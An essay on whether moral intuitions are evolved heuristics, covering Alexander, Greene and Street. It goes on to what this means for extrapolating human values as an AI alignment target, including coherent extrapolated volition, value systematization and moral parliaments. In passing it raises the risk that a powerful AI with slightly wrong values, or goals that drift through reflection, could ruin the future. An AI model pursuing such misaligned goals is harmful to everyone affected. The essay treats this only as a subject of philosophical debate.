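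Utilitarians also apply the heuristic far from the conditions in which it evolved. Helping a neighbour may bring a favour later, but someone who donates to a distant country can expect nothing back, and neither can someone who worries about the suffering of wild animals. Alexander thinks this is as far from the heuristic's original purpose as choosing a leafy suburb with pizza delivery is from searching for fertile land. A person might just as well say that they follow the urge to punish today and may follow the urge to relieve suffering tomorrow.

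A utilitarian could reply that they extended their concern from neighbours to strangers through reasoning, not empathy. If pain is bad for me and for my neighbour, it is hard to see why distance should make it less bad. But believers in desert can extend their principle in the same way, by insisting that the rich and powerful deserve punishment as much as anyone. Applying a value consistently can extend it to more people without showing that it was the right value to start from.

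### Mistakes, alarms and evolution

Thirteen years before Alexander's essay, Sunstein had also argued that many moral convictions are rules of thumb that people apply where the reasons for them don't apply. He was readier than Alexander to call the results mistakes. In one experiment he discusses, people chose between a car with a 2% chance of death from the impact of a serious crash and a car with a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill the driver. More than two-thirds chose the first car. Sunstein thinks they were applying a rule against rewarding betrayal, even though an airbag can't betray anyone.

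Most people buy an airbag to stay alive, so those who chose the first car seem to have failed by their own standard. Koehler and Gershoff, who ran the experiment, disagreed, because a safety device that kills people also damages trust. Such a standard is harder to find for retribution. Sunstein concedes that people who reject utilitarianism won't be embarrassed to learn that their judgements reduce welfare, and that they could call utilitarianism a heuristic that sometimes misfires. He relies instead on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that consequences count for something.

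The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thought this too neutral. Critics of utilitarianism often describe cases where it recommends something that feels wrong, such as framing an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. Singer replied that if the feeling is a heuristic, it is weak evidence against the theory. He thought people should work out their underlying values and separate them from the intuitions that merely serve those values.

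The legal scholar Barbara Fried asked how anyone can tell a rule of thumb from a principle. Somebody who says that a company should never knowingly sell a product that will kill ten people may be stating either. She proposed counting it as a principle if the person still holds it as an end in itself after scrutinizing it hard alongside their other principles. Simplicio's belief in retribution would probably count as a principle by this test.

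People who share a feeling can also disagree about whether to endorse it. Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked managers about an employee who had failed to post a package on time. Liberal and conservative managers both judged the employee more harshly when the consequences were severe. When asked to consider how they would have reacted to mild consequences, the liberals reduced the punishment, while the conservatives thought it appropriate to punish according to the result. This is close to the difference Alexander describes, since one group corrected a shared reaction and the other stood by it.

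In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene offers a reason to trust consequentialists more than deontologists, whose moral theories are built on rules, rights and duties. He argues that deontological judgements tend to come from emotion and that deontological philosophy is largely an attempt to justify them afterwards, while consequentialist judgements are more likely to involve real reasoning.

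His main evidence is that people respond differently to two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most would turn it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead, but most would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although this would also kill one and save five. A rule against using a person as a means does not explain the difference, because people also approve of turning the trolley onto a track that loops back to the five, where only one person's body would stop it from hitting them. Greene proposes that pushing someone is a kind of violence much older than abstract reasoning, and that it sets off an emotional alarm that flipping a switch does not.

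Greene accepts that consequentialism probably has an emotional component too, but suspects that its emotions work more like a currency than an alarm. That might make consequentialists better at trade-offs, but it would not show that they are weighing the right things, because a person can also weigh desert calmly. In *Deontology Defended*, Heinzelmann (2018) responds to a later version of Greene's argument, suggesting that emotion may determine all moral judgements, in which case consequentialists have no special advantage.

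The philosopher Selim Berker objected that Greene's science does little to support his moral conclusion. Somebody first has to decide that the difference between using hands and using a switch is morally irrelevant, and brain research can't show that it is. Greene called Berker's account of the science extremely misleading, but was grateful that Berker had forced him to sharpen his argument. Berker seems right on the moral point. Learning that your judgement depends on physical contact gives you reason to doubt it only if you think contact shouldn't matter.

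Evolution might still discredit every value at once. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, directs this challenge at realists, who believe that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If that influence had no connection to the independent truths, our values could match them only by luck, as a boat drifting with the wind and tides might happen to reach Bermuda. If realists say instead that selection guided people towards the truths, they have to explain why grasping them helped anyone to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that parents who valued their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not that survival was good in itself.

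This doesn't favour utility over desert, since selection shaped both. Street concludes that realism is mistaken. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, evolution merely helped cause those attitudes, and there is no separate truth that they could fail to match.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, sets out a common realist objection that the argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Few people want to say that what the evidence supports depends on their attitudes. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that evolution gives realists no new reason to worry, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, evolution gave people roughly the right values by making them seek pleasure and avoid pain. If they aren't, people's values are probably mistaken,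 and realists can accept that.

Even if Skarsaune is right, a value's origin can't by itself separate good values from bad ones. But knowing the origin does more to undermine a belief that something is built into the world than a value someone simply endorses. Somebody who believes that the universe is out of balance until a crime is avenged has inferred this from a strong feeling, and a better explanation of the feeling removes most of the support for the belief. If they just want murderers to suffer, they haven't made an inference that the explanation could correct. A utilitarian who thinks of utility as a quantity built into the world is open to the same challenge as the believer in cosmic balance.

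Critics of an endorsed value need grounds other than its origin. They can show that the value depends on something its holder considers irrelevant, as physical contact may be in the footbridge case, or that it conflicts with something the holder cares about more. The second criticism applies more readily to retribution than to the love of wilderness, because most people who want retribution also dislike suffering, though how much they dislike it varies.

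### Other people's utopias

Alexander recognizes that his second argument brings back the conflict he was trying to ease. If one person endorses utility and another endorses punishment, and neither can claim that their value has a better origin, then "now we have to fight". He responds by looking at why people crystallize different heuristics, but even people who crystallize the same ones may weigh them differently.

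Fluffy Buffalo asks about living in other people's utopias, and calls it condescending to say that the founders of a devout one have taken a shared value too far and deep down only want an orderly society. Fluffy Buffalo adds that this explanation wouldn't make the utopia any less like hell for someone who cares little about order and a great deal about what the founders gave up for it.

Another commenter, Aapje, replied that the question makes little sense because utopias assume people unlike us, and compared it to asking whether you would enjoy being a cow. Fluffy Buffalo answered that if being turned into a good communist goes against what you now think is worth striving for, that is a fundamental difference in values.

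An invented example shows how little disagreement this takes. Suppose that two people value only liberty and order, and agree about how much of each a society provides. Society A scores 10 for liberty and 4 for order, and society B scores 5 and 8. If a person gives liberty a weight of *w* and order a weight of 1 − *w*, they prefer A when

10*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*)

which means when *w* is above 4/9, or about 0.44. Someone with a weight of 0.4 will choose B, and someone with a weight of 0.5 will choose A. They have the same two values and the same facts, and neither has mistaken a means for an end. Each also thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as their own, by 6.8 to 6.4 in one case and 7 to 6.5 in the other. They would have little reason to treat each other as enemies, but if they had to found a single society together, one of them would have to give way.

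## What the argument means for extrapolating human values

The link to extrapolating values comes from Alexander's September post, *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, and from later writers who asked what people would want if they knew more and reflected further. His essay of 24 July doesn't discuss it. If people's values differ because they have crystallized their heuristics differently, it matters whether reflection would undo the crystallization.

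### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for extrapolating values is a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that programmers shouldn't give such an AI their own moral principles, since those principles might be wrong. Instead, the AI should work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, could think faster, had become more like the people they hope to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these wishes agree. People's wishes would also govern the extrapolation method, including which of their desires it counts.

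In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, so his extrapolated volition favours box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

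Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to give uncertain results. He used "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would want, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Two days after writing this, he decided such rules might make the starting procedure too hard to change. He kept the broader idea as a way for humanity to choose what should come next.

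The ladder raises a difficulty that Fred's cases don't have. Suppose a woman thinks promiscuity is wrong even when disease can be prevented. If she learns that the rule once protected people from infection and gives up any mistaken beliefs about present risks, she can still keep the endorsed value, because it never depended on those beliefs. She has no objection to safe promiscuity if the programmers extrapolate the rule's purpose, but she may want a much purer world than the present one if they extrapolate the endorsed value. The programmers can't decide which to extrapolate by learning more about disease.

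Other parts of Yudkowsky's formula also favour values a person endorses. A woman who values purity may wish she were purer, so making her more the person she wished she were would strengthen her commitment. She would also want the AI to count her feelings about purity, while a man who considers his disgust silly would want it to ignore his. Letting each of them decide is respectful, but it may leave both where they started on the ladder. Fred was easier to extrapolate because he had already disowned his hatred.

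A later account by Yudkowsky, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes a case closer to retribution. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations. The talk would persuade someone who cares about those effects, but Simplicio could accept everything he heard and still want the Capulets to suffer.

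### Choosing how to idealize a person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that no way of idealizing a person has special authority. Even if you should value whatever an ideal version of you would value, somebody still has to say which changes would make you ideal and which would only make you different.

Giving you full information is the obvious start, but facts don't determine how to weigh one ultimate aim against another, and the order in which you learned them might affect which values you ended up with. If you chose the procedure yourself, you may be as divided about procedures as about everything else, and it isn't clear why your opinion about procedures should overrule the values that a procedure would remove. Asking your ideal self to choose is circular, because that self would be the product of a procedure and might approve of it for that reason, just as someone brainwashed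 into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but would call it a revelation afterwards. An evolutionary account of purity could have a similar effect. A reader who values purity only as protection against disease, and learns that it no longer offers much, has corrected a belief. It is less clear what a reader has learned if the account merely makes purity feel foolish, since a value's origin can't discredit it by itself.

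One commenter replied that idealization is a useful guide to the good, though a poor definition of it. People could begin by removing the dangers and conflicts that keep them from thinking well, then continue in small steps, approving each before taking the next. Carlsmith agreed. He also thought that a person's plausible ideal selves might reject many of the same things even if they disagreed about what was best. Such agreement would probably be enough to justify deferring to them on some choices. It wouldn't settle the dispute about purity, because a person's ideal selves could disagree about purity itself.

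### Moral concepts far from ordinary cases

In the September post, Alexander gives a reason to expect moral differences to grow as people gain more power over the world. He starts from a point made by Thrasymachus, a commenter on the rationalist forum Less Wrong. Even when two qualities are strongly correlated, the person with the most of one rarely has the most of the other. People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip.

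Happiness is similar. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, but which countries rank happiest depends on the measure. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries come first for positive emotion, and African countries come first for a sense of meaning.

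Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy" from clear cases like these. She builds what he calls a classifier, which sorts new cases by their likeness to old ones. She can't learn from these cases whether happiness consists of satisfaction with life or of positive emotion, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. When she later compares a satisfied Finn with a cheerful Costa Rican, she will have an opinion about who is happier, but another child who learned from the same cases might have the opposite one.

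He thinks people learn morality this way too. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. If each pursued their principle without limit, he jokes, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers would spend eternity singing in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

This is a harder problem for extrapolation than the ladder. A purity rule had an original purpose, which researchers might discover. But if two classifiers fit all the cases people learned from, there may be no further fact about which one they were learning.

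A hypothetical example, not Alexander's, shows how such a difference can stay hidden. Suppose two people both value the amounts of pleasure (*x*) and achievement (*y*) in an outcome, but weight them differently.

| Outcome (*x*, *y*) | First person: 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* | Second person: 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 8 | 8 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (100, 0) | 70 | 30 |
| (0, 100) | 30 | 70 |
| (100, −100) | 40 | −40 |

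As long as pleasure and achievement rise and fall together, the two people give identical scores and have no reason to suspect they disagree. They rank (100, 0) and (0, 100) in opposite orders, but each still prefers the other's favourite to the ordinary good outcome, scoring them 30 and 8.

Alexander doubts that the "tails" metaphor fits morality for roughly this reason. Someone with an exceptional grip still has a fairly strong arm, but a believer would see a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not a second choice. He says he doesn't know how to describe this mathematically. The last row of the table gives one way, in which pursuing one good destroys the other, as retribution can destroy welfare.

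Alexander prefers to compare morality to the Bay Area's train map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all follow the same route. Then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Alexander says he intuitively wants to follow all the lines at once, so either destination seems repugnant to him. He expects utilitarians to split once creating people becomes easy, with some wanting more people and others wanting none. He and his former girlfriend already disagreed in this way.

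One commenter concluded that people should stick to actions that are acceptable under several moral systems. Another thought this was good advice for now, while nobody has the power to remake the world, but doubted that it would work for someone who had that power.

Alexander says this is a problem only for ethical subjectivists like himself, who think morality has something to do with our conception of it. He says ethical naturalists, who believe moral facts are facts about the natural world, can "just do the thing that's actually ethical". But the problem affects naturalists too, because they still have to find out what those facts are, and they learned their moral concepts from the same ordinary cases as everybody else.

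### Whether people would converge

Many writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, fear that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless future. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith quotes Alexander's September post and asks why the same argument wouldn't apply between humans. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness against suffering, while negative utilitarians give priority to preventing suffering. They may think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power one group would seek endless bliss and the other might seek an empty universe. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept spending the future in machines that produce ideal experiences, which Yudkowsky thinks would lose almost everything of value.

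Such people might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". In *time to think about asi constitutions*, a critic of Yudkowsky's proposal also objects that it assumes a good deal of convergence, and adds that even a coherent result might seem alien or undesirable to people today.

Carlsmith is wary of his own question, however. He doesn't think people should judge one another by what each would do as ruler of the universe, and he expects that many humans would rule it far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. People already live together without identical values, partly because checks and balances stop anyone from taking complete control. This fits Alexander's case against Ozy, which concerned neighbours and voters. Two people can have good reason to cooperate on a school budget even if each would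 find the other's plans for the universe terrible.

Another reply appears in the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, where a defender of extrapolation argues that most selfish preferences concern a person's own life, and that the universe has room for people to live very different lives. Arbital also allows for disagreement. If people's extrapolated wishes agree about avoiding extinction but not about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and not interfere with the toppings.

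Abundance would settle the dispute over Yellowstone and let Fluffy Buffalo stay out of the devout utopia. But abundance wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks promiscuity is wrong wherever it happens, or that a murderer must suffer. It also wouldn't resolve the dispute about creating happy people, because one side would just want to create more of them in a larger universe.

### Simplifying values or keeping them

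In *Value systematization* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how reflection might change values. He is mainly concerned that AI systems could develop dangerous goals this way, but he begins with humans. People systematize their values when they come to see several of them as special cases of something simpler and broader. They have to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals they already have.

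Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions but requires them to give up others. Somebody who valued honesty for its own sake might decide that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful. On Alexander's ladder, this person has turned an endorsed value back into a heuristic. Ngo also describes the opposite change, which he calls concretization. For example, somebody who wants to do good in general might gradually come to care mainly about one cause.

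An extrapolation that strongly favoured simplicity would therefore tend to discard many endorsed values, while one that strongly favoured conservatism would keep them. But simplicity doesn't always favour calculation, since "the guilty must suffer" is a much simpler principle than the game theory that might explain it.

A commenter asked why anybody would replace several values with one principle, since someone who values three things for their own sake and discovers a single principle behind them can use it as a shortcut and go on valuing all three. Ngo answered that unsystematized values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, which is a disadvantage of keeping them. Another commenter suggested that people could instead add exceptions as cases arise, much as chess experts refine their rules with practice. This seems a real alternative, because a person can decide that mercy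 outweighs desert in one case without first deciding what both are for.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is a more detailed account of values as learned heuristics. In their view, genes provide some simple reward circuits, and the brain learns most of the rest. A child who enjoys juice acquires a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations and favours plans that lead to juice. Adult values are large collections of these shards. Ngo is sympathetic, but warns that systematization could leave some shards with almost no influence.

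If Pope and Turner are right, a person's wish for purity or revenge reflects what their experiences rewarded. The evolutionary reason for punishing cheats might appear nowhere in the person's mind. In that case, programmers who extrapolated it would give the person a purpose they had never held. Alexander's account is broader because he allows heuristics to come from instinct and culture as well as childhood learning.

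Evidence from behaviour genetics seems to favour a larger role for genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences explain. Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. Estimates for political values are around 0.4. The family environment that siblings share usually explains much less.

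This evidence challenges theories that people get their values almost entirely from upbringing, but it doesn't show that genes specify values directly. Mathematical ability is probably heritable too, and evolution is very unlikely to have built in algebra. Genes could instead influence values by affecting how readily people learn from particular rewards. Either way, the evidence makes convergence a little less likely, because people with the same information and upbringing might still come to value different things.

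### An evolutionary definition of human values

Roger Dearnaley proposed an alternative to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025). He finds extrapolated volition too loosely defined and doubts that anyone can tell whether it would converge. He would have AI systems study human values as a set of evolved adaptations, including what individuals want for themselves and the sense of fairness that helps them live in groups.

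Dearnaley doesn't expect his definition to rank every outcome. Evolved intuitions clearly rule out killing everybody, but they leave many choices open, such as how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion. A commenter objected that human values conflict with one another, and that evolution gave people tribal loyalties as well as fairness. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what the great majority share. That avoids some of the conflict but leaves out most of what Alexander and Ozy were arguing about.

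Dearnaley runs into the ladder's problem when he considers sugar and fat. People evolved to like both, and now eat enough of them to cause diabetes and heart disease. He imagines AI systems deciding whether to respect these tastes, the tastes people would have if they had evolved for modern conditions, or some compromise. They might also invent better weight-loss drugs. He concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this question. For cases where the mismatch is serious and has no easy fix, he returns to something close to Yudkowsky's view, suggesting that AI systems should consider what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were also "more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

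Sugar is also one of the easier cases because, as Alexander observes, most people who love it don't want it to kill them, so they already have a reason of their own to resist the heuristic. Someone who believes in purity or moral desert may have no such reason. Making that person "more evolved" for a world with antibiotics and police cameras might remove the value they were asking others to respect.

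Programmers might give weight to both a heuristic's purpose and the endorsed value instead of choosing between them. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, examines how evolutionary challenges to moral beliefs affect aligning AI with human values, and favours a parliamentary approach. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, as Arbital describes it, imagined delegates bargain on behalf of rival moral theories, and each can use more of its limited influence on the decisions that matter most under its theory.

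The result depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in Bostrom's original fallback, under which a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of delegates truly want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If every other delegate would create heaven, the fallback is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

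to the other 99%. They would do slightly better by accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand almost everything. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the fallback.

Believers in desert don't want anything that extreme, but they do value something that others consider a harm. Programmers could protect everyone by choosing a fallback in which nobody may hurt anybody else. Simplicio would then have to make concessions elsewhere for every punishment he wanted, while Sophisticus would already have most of what he wanted when the bargaining began.
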